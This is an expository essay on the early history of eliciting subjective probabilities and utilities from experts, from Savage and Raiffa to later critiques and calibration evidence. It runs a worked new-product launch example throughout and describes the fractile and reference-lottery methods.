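# Eliciting probabilities and utilities from experts: the early methods and how good the answers were

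## Subjective probability, utility and why analysts had to ask for them

Decision analysis is a method for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. It requires a probability for each uncertain event and a utility for each possible result, which measures how much the decision maker wants that result. An analyst can take the probabilities from records of similar past cases, but often there are none, and the analyst has to question people to turn their judgments into numbers. This questioning is called elicitation, or assessment or encoding in older texts. Analysts at Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere began using it with engineers, marketing staff and executives in the late 1950s and the 1960s.

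Analysts had to ask experts for subjective probabilities because business decisions depended on them. In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002), one of the field's founders, recalls that a typical business problem had several uncertainties at once, and that some of them called for the judgment of production managers, marketing specialists or financial experts, with no chance of collecting sample data.

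### A product launch

Suppose a manufacturer with total assets of $10 million has designed a new kind of pump and must decide whether to launch it. Nobody has sold such a pump before, so there are no sales figures. The production line may not work at an acceptable cost, in which case the firm will abandon the project and lose $4 million. If the line works, the firm will gain $9 million if demand is strong and lose $5 million if it is weak. The chief engineer puts the chance that the line will work at 0.8. The marketing manager puts the chance of strong demand at 0.6 if the pump reaches the market.

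A decision tree is a diagram of a decision problem, with a fork for each choice and each uncertain event. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it.

| Path | Probability | Gain or loss | Assets afterwards | Logarithm of assets in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, line works, strong demand | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | +$9m | $19m | 2.944 |
| Launch, line works, weak demand | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | −$5m | $5m | 1.609 |
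| Launch, line fails | 0.20 | −$4m | $6m | 1.792 |
| No launch | 1.00 | 0 | $10m | 2.303 |

The simplest rule is to multiply each gain or loss by its probability and add the results. Launching then has an expected value of 0.48 × 9 − 0.32 × 5 − 0.20 × 4, or $1.92 million, so the firm should go ahead.

Its owners may disagree, because they have a 52% chance of losing money and the worst result would cost them half of everything they have. Daniel Bernoulli had noticed in 1738 that people who buy insurance do not maximise expected money. He proposed that they maximise expected utility instead, with utility equal to the logarithm of wealth (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004, *Decision Analysis in Management Science*). On a logarithmic curve, halving one's wealth lowers utility by as much as doubling it raises utility. If the owners' attitude to risk follows that curve, launching has an expected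 utility of 2.29 and staying out has 2.30, so the firm should not launch.

The certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble, expresses this seemingly tiny gap in money. For these owners, the launch is as good as holding $9.84 million for certain, which is less than the $10 million they already hold. The answer depends on their asset position (total wealth after an outcome), not only on the gain or loss. With the same curve and $100 million in assets, the owners would value the launch at about $1.7 million and take it.

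So three of the inputs can come only from people: the engineer's 0.8, the marketing manager's 0.6 and the owners' utility curve. Small differences in them can change the decision. Judged by expected money, the launch is worthwhile if the probability of strong demand is above 0.43. With the logarithmic curve, the threshold rises to about 0.615, so the marketing manager could have reversed the decision by answering 0.65 instead of 0.6.

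### Probability as a degree of belief

Many statisticians of the 1950s would have refused to assign any probability to demand for the pump. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) called their view objectivistic. It holds that probability applies only to repeatable events, such as coin tosses, and that the only evidence for it comes from observing the repetitions. The firm will launch this pump once, so on this view strong demand either has no probability or has a probability of 1 or 0, depending on whether demand turns out to be strong. Savage defended a personalistic view, on which probability measures a particular person's confidence in a particular proposition. Two reasonable people with the same evidence may therefore give different numbers. Such a number is called a subjective, personal or judgmental probability.

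Savage explained what such a number means in terms of choice. In his example, a man has a brown egg and a white egg, both unbroken. Someone offers him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with fresh ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

That gives only an order. We can get a number if the person can also stake the prize on something whose chances are clear to her. Suppose the marketing manager has a coin that she firmly believes is fair. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences, all equally likely in her eyes. If she would rather stake a prize on strong demand than on any 614 of the sequences, but would rather stake it on 615 sequences than on strong demand, then her probability of strong demand lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, which is 0.60 to two decimal places.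 More tosses would narrow the range. Savage mentioned such a coin as one way to get from comparisons to numbers, though he built his own theory on a slightly different assumption.

These comparisons offer the same prize on both sides to separate the manager's beliefs from her attitude to risk. If she refuses to bet her house on strong demand, she may doubt that demand will be strong, or she may simply dislike the risk. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, saw in the 1920s that such choices reflect both belief and desire, and showed how to infer both from a person's preferences among gambles. In *La prévision*, the Italian mathematician de Finetti (1937) also derived probabilities from betting. Savage took most of his view of probability from de Finetti but objected that the betting method works only for very small stakes, or for people whose utility rises in proportion to money.

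### Utility, and what the axioms establish

The modern definition of utility comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, published in 1944 by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Smith and von Winterfeldt point out that their axioms for utility followed in an appendix to the second edition of 1947. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and used them to measure preference. If the best result has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any result in between is the probability p at which a person is indifferent between having that result for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best result with probability p and the worst otherwise.

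For the pump firm, the best result is $19 million in assets and the worst is $5 million. Owners with a logarithmic curve would find their present $10 million as good as a gamble with a 0.52 chance of the best result and otherwise the worst, so its utility is 0.52. Owners who cared only about expected money would need only a 0.36 chance. The utility of $6 million is 0.14 on the same scale. The launch scores 0.48 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.14 + 0.32 × 0, or 0.51, again just below the 0.52 for staying out. These figures differ from the logarithms in the table because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the ranking is the same.

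Savage combined the two ideas. His axioms concern only preferences among actions. One requires the ordering of actions to be complete, meaning that a person prefers one of any two actions or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Another is the sure-thing principle. If two launch plans would lose the same amount if the production line failed, the choice between them should depend only on what they would bring if the line worked. A further axiom requires that the size of a prize not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on to win it.

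Savage proved from the full set that a person who satisfies it chooses as if she had a single probability for every event and a utility for every result, and always took the action with the highest expected utility. She need never have thought of these numbers. An analyst can recover them from her choices if the choices are coherent, meaning that they agree with one another and with the rules of probability and utility.

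Savage called his theory "a code of consistency for the person applying it", and he contrasted it with a system of predictions about the world. Satisfying the axioms does not make a probability of 0.6 accurate. The axioms also imply that Savage could determine his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but he admitted that he could do so only roughly. A second layer of probabilities does not capture this vagueness, because the two layers average out to a single exact-looking number. For example, an even chance that the right figure is 0.5 and an even chance that it is 0.7 average out to 0.6.

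The axioms do not describe how people behave. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published an example in which his own preferences violated them, as did those of many others, including Savage. Savage regarded the axioms as a normative theory, a standard for choice, and after thinking the problem over he changed his preferences to fit them. *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis* (Dyer and Smith, 2021) distinguishes normative theory from descriptive research on how people decide unaided and from prescriptive work, which helps people decide better. Decision analysis is prescriptive, so it has to get usable numbers from people who are not perfectly coherent.

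Savage distrusted asking people directly which event seemed more probable, since the answer might have no bearing on what they do. Experiments with real stakes cost too much. For a theory meant to guide a person's own decisions, he favoured a middle course, asking what the person would do in a described situation.

### Coherent answers and calibrated answers

In Savage's example of incoherence, someone considers all 32 possible sequences of five coin tosses equally likely, but also thinks that four or five heads are more probable than heads on both of the first two tosses. Six sequences have four or five heads, while eight begin with two heads, so his opinions conflict. He has to change one of them, and the theory does not determine which. Most people would keep the opinion they feel surer of, here the equal chances, and correct the other. For de Finetti, the practical use of the rules of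 probability was that they let a person replace a judgment that is hard to make directly with easier ones. The pump firm's tree does the same when it splits the prospects of the launch into a question for the engineer and a question for the marketing manager.

In the tree, demand was either strong or weak, but real demand can take many values. For such quantities, analysts ask for fractiles. A fractile is the value that an uncertain quantity has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose the marketing manager sees a 25% chance that first-year sales will fall below 4,000 pumps, a 50% chance that they will fall below 6,000 and a 75% chance that they will fall below 9,000. These are her 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 fractiles. The interquartile range lies between the 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles, here 4,000 and 9,000, and should contain the true figure half the time. She might add a 0.01 fractile of 1,500 and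 a 0.99 fractile of 20,000. A true value outside those two limits is called a surprise, and about two in every hundred such estimates should produce one.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them occur. Testing calibration takes many cases. A single product launch can hardly test it, because weak sales do not show that a 0.6 probability of strong sales was wrong.

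Probabilities can be coherent without being well calibrated. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 product launches a 0.9 chance of breaking even and a 0.1 chance of not doing so. For any two unrelated launches, he puts the chance that both break even at 0.81. His answers are perfectly coherent because none of them conflict. But if only 60 of the products break even, he is badly overconfident, meaning that his probabilities are too extreme for how often he is right. A colleague who said 0.6 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but her answers would not have helped anyone tell the good products from the bad. She lacks what Smith and von Winterfeldt call resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to different cases.

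Poor calibration costs money. Suppose that events to which the pump firm's marketing manager gives a probability of 0.6 actually happen 70% of the time. The firm has then turned down a launch that it should have made, given its owners' utility curve, and checking her answers against one another would not have revealed the mistake.

### Harvard and Stanford

Robert Schlaifer, who first brought subjective probability into business teaching at Harvard, had read none of these theorists. He was a classical scholar who took over the Business School's statistics course when its only statistician retired. He read the standard authors, concluded that they had missed a manager's main problem, deciding under uncertainty, and began to teach his own version, based on managers' subjective probabilities. His *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* came out in 1959. Savage later confirmed that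 Schlaifer had developed his ideas independently.

The mathematician Howard Raiffa joined him from Columbia University in 1957, and in 1961 they published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a reference work meant to show that subjective methods could do whatever classical statistics did. In its basic problem, a decision maker chooses an experiment, sees the result, chooses an action and then learns the truth. The pump firm, for instance, could try the pump in one region first. Suppose the trial will go well with probability 0.8 if demand is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Classical statisticians accepted those two numbers but would not give demand itself a probability, and without one the firm cannot work out how likely a good trial is or what it would imply about demand. With the marketing manager's probability of 0.6 for strong demand, the chance of a good trial is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3,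 or 0.60. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a good trial raises the probability of strong demand to 0.48/0.60, or 0.8, and a bad one lowers it to 0.3. The firm should launch after a good trial but not after a bad one.

Raiffa and Schlaifer soon found this scheme too narrow, since many business problems offer no experiment. From 1961 to 1964 they ran a weekly seminar called Decision Under Uncertainty. Raiffa said in an interview with Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that half-baked ideas had priority there. He had earlier drawn trees for games, with known odds at every chance fork. For business problems he put the decision maker's own probabilities at those forks.

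Ronald Howard was doing similar work at Stanford. He was the first to use the name "decision analysis" in print, in a 1966 paper, and that year, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, he created a Decision Analysis Group at the research institute SRI. Raiffa, who had been teaching a course in decision analysis since 1964, had come up with the name independently.

By then the Harvard analysts and their students had collected probabilities from many working experts, including design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. Raiffa recalled that these experts gave their numbers willingly, although sceptics had predicted that they would not cooperate. He also recalled that their interquartile ranges contained only about a third of the true values, when they should have contained half.

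## The sceptics' claim that real experts cannot supply the numbers

Critics of elicitation made four claims that are easy to confuse: that experts would not cooperate, that they had no such numbers in their heads, that personal opinions had no place in science, and that whatever numbers they gave would be worthless. *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions* (Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan, 2005) mentions sceptics who think that nobody can elicit probabilities, or that perhaps nobody should, and even those two complaints need different answers. An engineer who readily says 0.8 has shown that he will cooperate, but he may have made the number up on the spot.

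### Will experts cooperate?

There was good reason to expect experts to refuse to give probabilities, since they gained little by answering and could lose a good deal. An engineer who tells his employer that a production line will "probably" work commits himself to very little. If he says 0.8, and gives such numbers regularly, the employer can count how often he was right. A manager may also treat the 0.8 as a promise and blame the engineer when the line fails.

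Raiffa recalled that in 1958 even statisticians who shared his view of probability doubted that anyone could apply it. They thought the method too complicated, and they expected real experts to withhold their judgments. He and Schlaifer wrote their 1961 reference work to answer the first complaint. Their evidence against the second was their fieldwork at DuPont, Ford and elsewhere. Raiffa told Fienberg in their interview that the experts had been "more than willing" to give probabilities for real problems.

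This is the memory of one participant, Raiffa, about forty years after the events, and his two accounts date the fieldwork differently. The memoir places it between 1958 and 1961, but in the interview he described learning to elicit judgments as a new task in about 1963. Both may be right if the work went on for several years. The memoir's reference list includes no publication of the DuPont or Ford data, which matters more than the dates. Raiffa also didn't say how many experts he approached or whether any refused, and the most reluctant may never have agreed to meet him. Still, a few willing experts are enough to refute the claim that experts will not answer at all.

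Organisations have sometimes been more reluctant to state probabilities than the people in them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean favourable odds, but the general who wrote it had expected readers to understand "not too good".

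### Do experts have such numbers in their heads?

Suppose the pump firm's marketing manager says 0.6, but would have said 0.7 if the analyst had asked about weak demand first. Then it is hard to regard the 0.6 as a measure of a belief she already held.

The statistician Robert Winkler, who ran an early experiment on ways of asking for probabilities, accepted much of this in 1967. He thought that a person has knowledge she cannot easily express in numbers, and that questioning helps her construct a distribution from it rather than uncovering a "true" one she already has. Different questions may lead her to look at the problem differently and so give different distributions. Raiffa and Schlaifer took a similar approach. They warned experts to expect inconsistent answers, asked for the same judgment in more than one way, and used the conflicts to make the experts think harder.

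A constructed number can still be good or bad. A surveyor does not know the value of a house before he inspects it, but his valuation can be close to the eventual price or far from it. On the constructive view, though, the number has no authority simply as a report of the expert's state of mind. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concluded that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument that compares a decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The comparison is sometimes convincing, but sometimes another argument is better.

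The statistician David Freedman was more hostile. In *Issues in the Foundations of Statistics*, Freedman (1995) wrote that, in his experience, neither decision makers nor their statisticians have prior probabilities, meaning probabilities held before seeing the data. He might consider one event very likely and another unlikely without being able to put a figure on either, even to one decimal place. Savage's theorem did not help, because it assumes a complete set of preferences. Real people prefer some actions to others, have no preference between many more, and cannot imagine some until the moment arrives.

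Freedman also denied that a rational person has to obey the axioms. He said he would probably reconsider if he caught himself violating the sure-thing principle, but he did not think the axioms as a whole captured real decisions. Someone choosing among job offers may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, perhaps for reasons it would be a mistake to ignore. A bond trader with such preferences would probably lose a lot of money because bonds, unlike job offers, are actively traded.

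Analysts can concede most of this and still argue that a rough probability, made up to fit a person's few firm intuitions, is good enough. Freedman called this the fallback defence. He replied that nobody can measure the error in such a number, since it approximates nothing outside the analyst's own framework, and that proof of its superiority in real problems was "conspicuously absent". The second reply is a fair demand for evidence. The first is correct if the number is meant to measure a belief, but its error can still be measured against events. If demand turns out to be strong in only 40% of the cases to which the manager gives 0.6, those probabilities are 20 percentage points too high, even if she never held a definite belief.

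Even de Finetti accepted that in most everyday and scientific uses of his approach, people need only adjust their beliefs qualitatively, without numerical probabilities, when they get new information. The pump firm's owners would need a number, because their threshold with the logarithmic curve is about 0.615 and "fairly likely" could mean a probability above or below it.

### Choices that fit no probability

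Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, raised a difficulty for Savage's way of getting probabilities from choices. He described situations in which many reasonable people make choices that fit no probabilities. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows.

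| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. Preferring A to B implies that they think red is more probable than black. Preferring D to C implies that they think black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red. The two choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, as do C and D, so the choice within each pair should depend only on what the bets pay if the ball is red or black. In those cases C pays the same as A, and D the same as B, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

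These people choose the bets with known odds, A over B and D over C. Ellsberg showed that a simple rule can describe such behaviour. The rule values each bet at a weighted average of its value on the best guess about the urn and its value in the worst case. With a weight of three quarters on the best guess (30 black, 30 yellow) and one quarter on the worst case, A is worth about $33, B $25, C $58 and D $67, which reproduces both preferences. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself persisted in such choices after thinking them over, that Schlaifer kept to the axioms, and that Raiffa was tempted to violate them but felt guilty about it.

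Raiffa answered him in the same year. In his example, a fair coin is tossed and you choose between two packages. The first gives you A on heads and D on tails, and the second gives you B on heads and C on tails. If you prefer A to B and D to C, you should prefer the first package. But both packages give an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. The argument is neat but not decisive, because a person who dislikes unknown odds can reply that the coin removes them. B and C are each unattractive alone, but together they cover every colour, so she need not value the package as the average of its parts.

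A marketing manager may feel the same way about demand for a new pump. She might pay no more than 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if demand is strong, and no more than 30 cents for one worth $1 if demand is weak. An analyst who elicited her probabilities from these prices would get 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8 rather than 1.

### Asking for a range of probabilities

Several statisticians proposed accepting such answers as they stand. From the 1950s I. J. Good argued that a person's judgments fix only lower and upper limits for many probabilities. C. A. B. Smith connected these limits to betting odds in 1961, and Peter Walley developed a general theory in a 1991 book. In betting terms, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy a $1 ticket on the event, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell one. The manager's lower probability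 of strong demand is 0.5. Her upper probability is 0.7, because she would pay only 30 cents for a ticket against strong demand. Between 50 and 70 cents, she would neither buy nor sell a ticket on strong demand.

If the firm judges the launch by expected money, her range of 0.5 to 0.7 is enough to decide, because all of it is above the threshold of 0.43. With the owners' logarithmic curve, the threshold is 0.615, which falls inside the range, so her answer does not determine the decision. A regional trial could settle it. With the same odds of a good trial as before, a good result would move her range to between 0.73 and 0.86, and a bad one to between 0.22 and 0.40. The first range is entirely above 0.615 and the second entirely below it, so the owners would know what to do in either case, even though she gave only a range.

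*All statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, who argued in 2009 that it is more rational to admit that one lacks the information for a prior than to pretend to have it. An expert can admit this by giving a range instead of a single number, but someone who cannot choose between 0.6 and 0.62 may find it just as hard to say whether her lower limit is 0.5 or 0.48. The owners must also still make a decision when the range does not settle it.

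### Do personal opinions belong in science?

When Raiffa taught statistics at Columbia, his colleagues asked him why he wanted to bring "squishy judgmental, psychological stuff" into what they regarded as a science. He admired them and kept his change of mind to himself. When he worried about how statisticians at Harvard would receive his new view, William Cochran told him that he would grow up. The objection had support elsewhere. In *Statistical priesthood*, the Dutch mathematician van Dantzig (1957) noted that the subjectivist view was regaining adherents because of economic decision theory, and he critically examined Savage's book.

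The objection has force because scientists have to persuade one another. Under Savage's theory, two marketing managers with the same evidence can put the probability of strong demand at 0.3 and 0.8 without either making a mistake. Freedman asked why one person's opinion should matter to others. Le Cam (1977), in *A note on metastatistics*, complained that the theory gives people no way to communicate the reasons for their opinions to others.

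Subjectivists often reply that evidence will bring people's probabilities closer together. If the trial goes well in one region, the two managers' probabilities become 0.53 and 0.91, and they would still give the owners opposite advice. Good trials in five unrelated regions would raise the probabilities to 0.98 and nearly 1. But Freedman pointed out that in complex problems a difference in priors can remain however much data people collect, and in many of Raiffa's business problems there was no data to collect.

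A better answer is to publish the reasons with the number. Kadane (2020) holds that analysts should explain and defend the reasoning behind their beliefs because readers may not share those beliefs. This answers Le Cam's complaint in practice, though the explanation has to come from outside the theory. The classical approach also relies on judgment. Savage remarked that the school of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson stressed that statistical inference is ultimately subjective. Freedman, a committed objectivist, agreed that objectivists often have to rely on judgment and experience, but he did not think this made them Bayesians, since people can use what they know without turning it into probabilities.

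Savage's best-known reply, as Raiffa reported it in the memoir, was "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Raiffa explained that the void meant making no use of judgment at all. In the interview he presented the remark as a reply to his Columbia colleagues, but in the memoir he presented it as a reply to the complaint that it seems wrong to build a logical edifice on such imperfect data.

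This reply to the Columbia statisticians works for business decisions. The pump firm has to launch or stay out, and either choice implies a judgment about demand, whether or not the owners state it. Raiffa thought the real difference between him and his colleagues was in the problems they worked on. He typically asked how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown, while they asked what they could learn about a population from a sample. A scientist with a sample, by contrast with the firm, can publish the data, show how probable they would be under each hypothesis, and leave readers to apply their own opinions.

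The remark answers the complaint about imperfect data only if imperfect numbers are still of some use, and they may not be. Suppose that demand is strong in only half of the cases to which the marketing manager gives a probability of 0.65. Her number would persuade the owners to launch. But with a true chance of 0.5, launching is worth only as much to them as holding $8.8 million for certain, and they already have $10 million, so they would do better to ignore her number and not launch.

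### Are exact numbers falsely precise?

A related objection is that a figure such as 0.6 suggests more knowledge than anyone has. John Stuart Mill thought that probabilities were of no real value unless they came from large amounts of reliable data. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The pump firm would stay out at 6 in 10 and launch at 7 in 10, but the distinction helps it only if its experts can tell such chances apart.

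Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The 380 questions concerned world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers graded each forecast by its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not. They then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a broader category and graded it again. If exact numbers add only noise, the rounding should not make the scores worse.

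The table gives the average rise in the Brier score, so larger figures mean a greater loss of accuracy. The official scale has the seven verbal categories recommended to US intelligence analysts; "even chance", for example, covers 45% to 55%. The three-category scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and the two-category scale to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

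| Forecasters | Official seven-step scale | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their scores were already very low. The median losses are smaller, at 10% for seven equal steps and 142% for two.

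So the sceptics are wrong about numbers in general but partly right about very fine ones. Most forecasters could distinguish more than two or three levels of probability, and replacing their numbers with phrases such as "we judge" lost that information. Grouping their forecasts into seven well-chosen categories lost very little. Rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, as it would if people went too close to 0 or 1. An hour of training in probability predicted who gained from precision, but education and skill with numbers hardly did.

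The experiment has limits as evidence about business experts. Friedman and colleagues did the rounding themselves and did not compare people who answered in words with people who answered in numbers. The forecasters were volunteers who made their forecasts, on average, only 76 days before the question closed. Their task differed from that of an engineer judging an unbuilt production line.

### Are the numbers worth anything?

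Raiffa did not dismiss the suspicion that the numbers might be worthless, and he described the problem to Fienberg as "garbage in and garbage out". A decision tree gives a precise recommendation whether a probability of 0.6 comes from ten years in the pump trade or from a guess. The calculation can make a guess look more respectable, and checks for coherence will not show that it was a guess.

An analyst can reduce the harm from inaccurate estimates by trying other values. If the firm would launch at any probability above 0.43, it hardly matters whether the manager's 0.6 should have been 0.55. But the analyst still has to know how far off the manager might be. If her estimates can be off by 30 points, the true figure could be 0.3, and the decision to launch is in doubt. Someone has to compare many of her forecasts, or those of people like her, with what happened, because the size of her errors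 can't be worked out by arguing about the meaning of probability.

The comparison needs a fair number of cases. With only 20 quantities, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 13% chance of doing about as badly as Raiffa's experts did, with seven or fewer true values falling inside her interquartile ranges. With 100 quantities, the chance of 33 or fewer is below one in a thousand.

A poor result would not necessarily prove the sceptics right either. If ranges meant to contain half of the true values reliably contain a third, and the errors follow a bell curve around the expert's median, an analyst can correct the ranges by widening them about 57%. Her judgments would be biased but still useful. They would be garbage if they had no steady relation to the outcomes, or if the firm could do as well without her, using past records or a simple rule.

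## How engineers and market specialists were asked for probabilities in the 1960s

First-year sales of a new pump could be anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and no marketing manager can give a separate probability for every figure. Analysts instead ask her a few questions and draw a curve through the answers. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes two ways to ask. The analyst can name a probability and ask for the corresponding value, or name a value and ask for its probability. The fractile method, which Schlaifer and Raiffa taught at Harvard, uses the first approach.

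The questions had to suit people with little mathematics. In the mid-1960s Schlaifer introduced a compulsory course for the 800 first-year students of the Business School, built on cases about decisions under uncertainty. Raiffa told Fienberg that some of the less numerate students did not appreciate it, and that the students burned one of Schlaifer's books at the end of the semester.

### The fractile method

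The analyst begins with the median, or 0.50 fractile, by asking the manager for a figure that actual sales are equally likely to exceed or fall short of. She only has to judge when the two outcomes seem equally likely, without stating a numerical probability. He can help by offering an imaginary prize and asking which side of the figure she would rather bet on.

Next he asks her to suppose that sales fall below her median, and to split that lower range into two parts that seem equally likely. The dividing point is her 0.25 fractile, because half of a half is a quarter. Splitting the upper range the same way gives her 0.75 fractile.

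For the extremes, he asks for a sales figure so low that there is only one chance in a hundred of selling fewer, and one so high that there is only one chance in a hundred of selling more. These questions are harder. Repeated halving would take six or seven steps to reach one chance in a hundred, so in practice she has to judge a small probability directly, and few people have much experience of events that rare.

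The analyst then plots the five points, with sales on the horizontal axis and the chance of selling fewer units on the vertical axis, and draws a smooth S-shaped curve through them. He can use the curve to find the probability of any range of sales.

### A market specialist's first-year sales

Suppose the pump firm's marketing manager gives 6,000 pumps as her median. She then splits the range below it into two equally likely parts at 5,000, and the range above it at 9,000. Her answers are coherent so far, because any three figures in rising order would be.

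The analyst now asks whether she would rather bet that sales will be between 5,000 and 9,000 or outside that range. Her earlier answers imply that the two bets are equally good, but she prefers to bet on the outside. He leaves her to revise the figures herself and asks what could bring sales below 5,000. She realises that she had been picturing slow orders in an ordinary year and had not considered that a rival might cut its price. She lowers her 0.25 fractile to 4,000 and then finds the two bets equally attractive. She gives 1,500 and 20,000 as the extremes.

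He next reverses the question and asks for the chance of selling more than 10,000. She says 0.30. But she has already given a chance of only 0.25 to selling more than 9,000, and any sales above 10,000 are also above 9,000, so she has to change one of the two answers.

When he reads both answers back to her, she realizes that 0.30 was her probability that one large irrigation company would place an order. She thinks sales would pass 10,000 two times in three with that order, and almost certainly would not without it. The chance of passing 10,000 is therefore 0.30 × 2/3, or 0.20, which fits the rest of her answers. She could instead have kept 0.30 as that chance and moved her 0.75 fractile above 10,000.

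| Chance of selling fewer | Pumps | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,500 | her answer |
| 0.10 | 2,800 | the curve |
| 0.25 | 4,000 | her revised answer |
| 0.30 | 4,400 | the curve |
| 0.50 | 6,000 | her answer |
| 0.70 | 8,200 | the curve |
| 0.75 | 9,000 | her answer |
| 0.80 | 10,000 | her revised answer |
| 0.90 | 12,500 | the curve |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | her answer |

A decision tree has room for only a few branches, so the analyst divides the curve into five slices of equal probability and represents each by its middle value. These values are the 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 fractiles. Their average is about 6,800 pumps, above the median of 6,000, because the curve extends further above the median than below it. Using the median as the average would understate expected sales by more than a tenth.

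The first repair also changes the firm's decision. Suppose that "strong demand" means sales of at least 5,200 pumps. The curve would have given strong demand a probability of about 0.7 with the 0.25 fractile at 5,000, but gives about 0.6 with the fractile at 4,000. The owners launch only if the probability is above 0.615, so they would have launched on her first answers but would not launch on her second.

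The order of questions is a weakness of the method. Every answer after the first depends on the median, and people who start from one figure and work outwards may not go far enough. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, report that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained overly narrow ranges this way. Asking the expert whether she would bet inside or outside the middle range gives her a chance to notice the problem, but it can't help if she is as confident about the range as she was about its ends.

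### Comparing an event with a lottery

Some questions concern a single event, such as whether the production line will work, so there is no range of values to split in half. For these questions, analysts use a reference lottery, a gamble whose chances are obvious. This is the practical form of Savage's comparison with sequences of coin tosses.

The chief engineer chooses between two bets with the same prize: he wins the first if the line works and the second if he draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. He prefers to bet on the line when 50 of the balls are red, and on the urn when 90 are. The analyst tries numbers in between until the engineer has no preference, which happens at 80 red balls. The analyst infers from this choice, without asking for a probability directly, that the engineer's probability that the line will work is 0.8. Later interviewers replaced the urn with a wheel that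 had an adjustable coloured sector.

The comparison gives the right number only if the prize is worth the same to the expert whether or not the line works. That may well be false for someone whose career depends on the project. Suppose the marketing manager, who gives strong demand a probability of 0.6, will also get a large bonus if demand is strong, so that the prize would then be worth 20% less to her. A bet on strong demand is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48 of the prize's full value. A bet on the urn can pay off whether or not demand is strong, so the prize is worth on average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.88 of its full value, and each red ball is worth a hundredth of that. She will be indifferent between the two bets at about 55 red balls, and the analyst will write down 0.55 instead of 0.60.

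She must also not dislike unknown odds in themselves. If she does, her probabilities for strong and weak demand may add up to less than 1, as they did when she priced tickets on the two outcomes, and the analyst will notice only if he asks about both. In the 2001 guide *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, Renooij recommends preparing questions about both an event and its complement for a related reason, to limit overconfidence and overestimation.

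Lotteries also take time, though a firm launching a single pump has enough time to use them. Renooij warns that the careful methods become infeasible when a model needs hundreds or thousands of probabilities, and that the quicker ones produce more biased answers.

### Drawing the curve directly

An expert can also draw a density, a curve whose height shows how likely each value is relative to the others. The analyst asks for the most likely sales figure and then for the figures on either side that are half as likely. The marketing manager's curve peaks at about 4,200 pumps and falls to half its peak height at about 2,100 and 8,500.

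Many people find a hill easier to picture than an S-shaped curve, and the drawing shows at once whether they have one typical outcome in mind or two. If the irrigation company's order would either come in full or not at all, the manager might draw a second hump on the right, which could easily go unnoticed if the manager gave only five fractiles.

The peak of the curve marks the most likely figure, but it can be mistaken for the median or the average. Her opinion gives a most likely figure of 4,200, a median of 6,000 and an average of about 6,800. Someone who asks for her "best guess" without saying which of these he means could be out by about 2,600 pumps. The expert also has to draw the curve in the right proportions, because probability corresponds to the area under it and a long, low tail can hold a good deal of that area.

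### Knowledge as an imaginary sample

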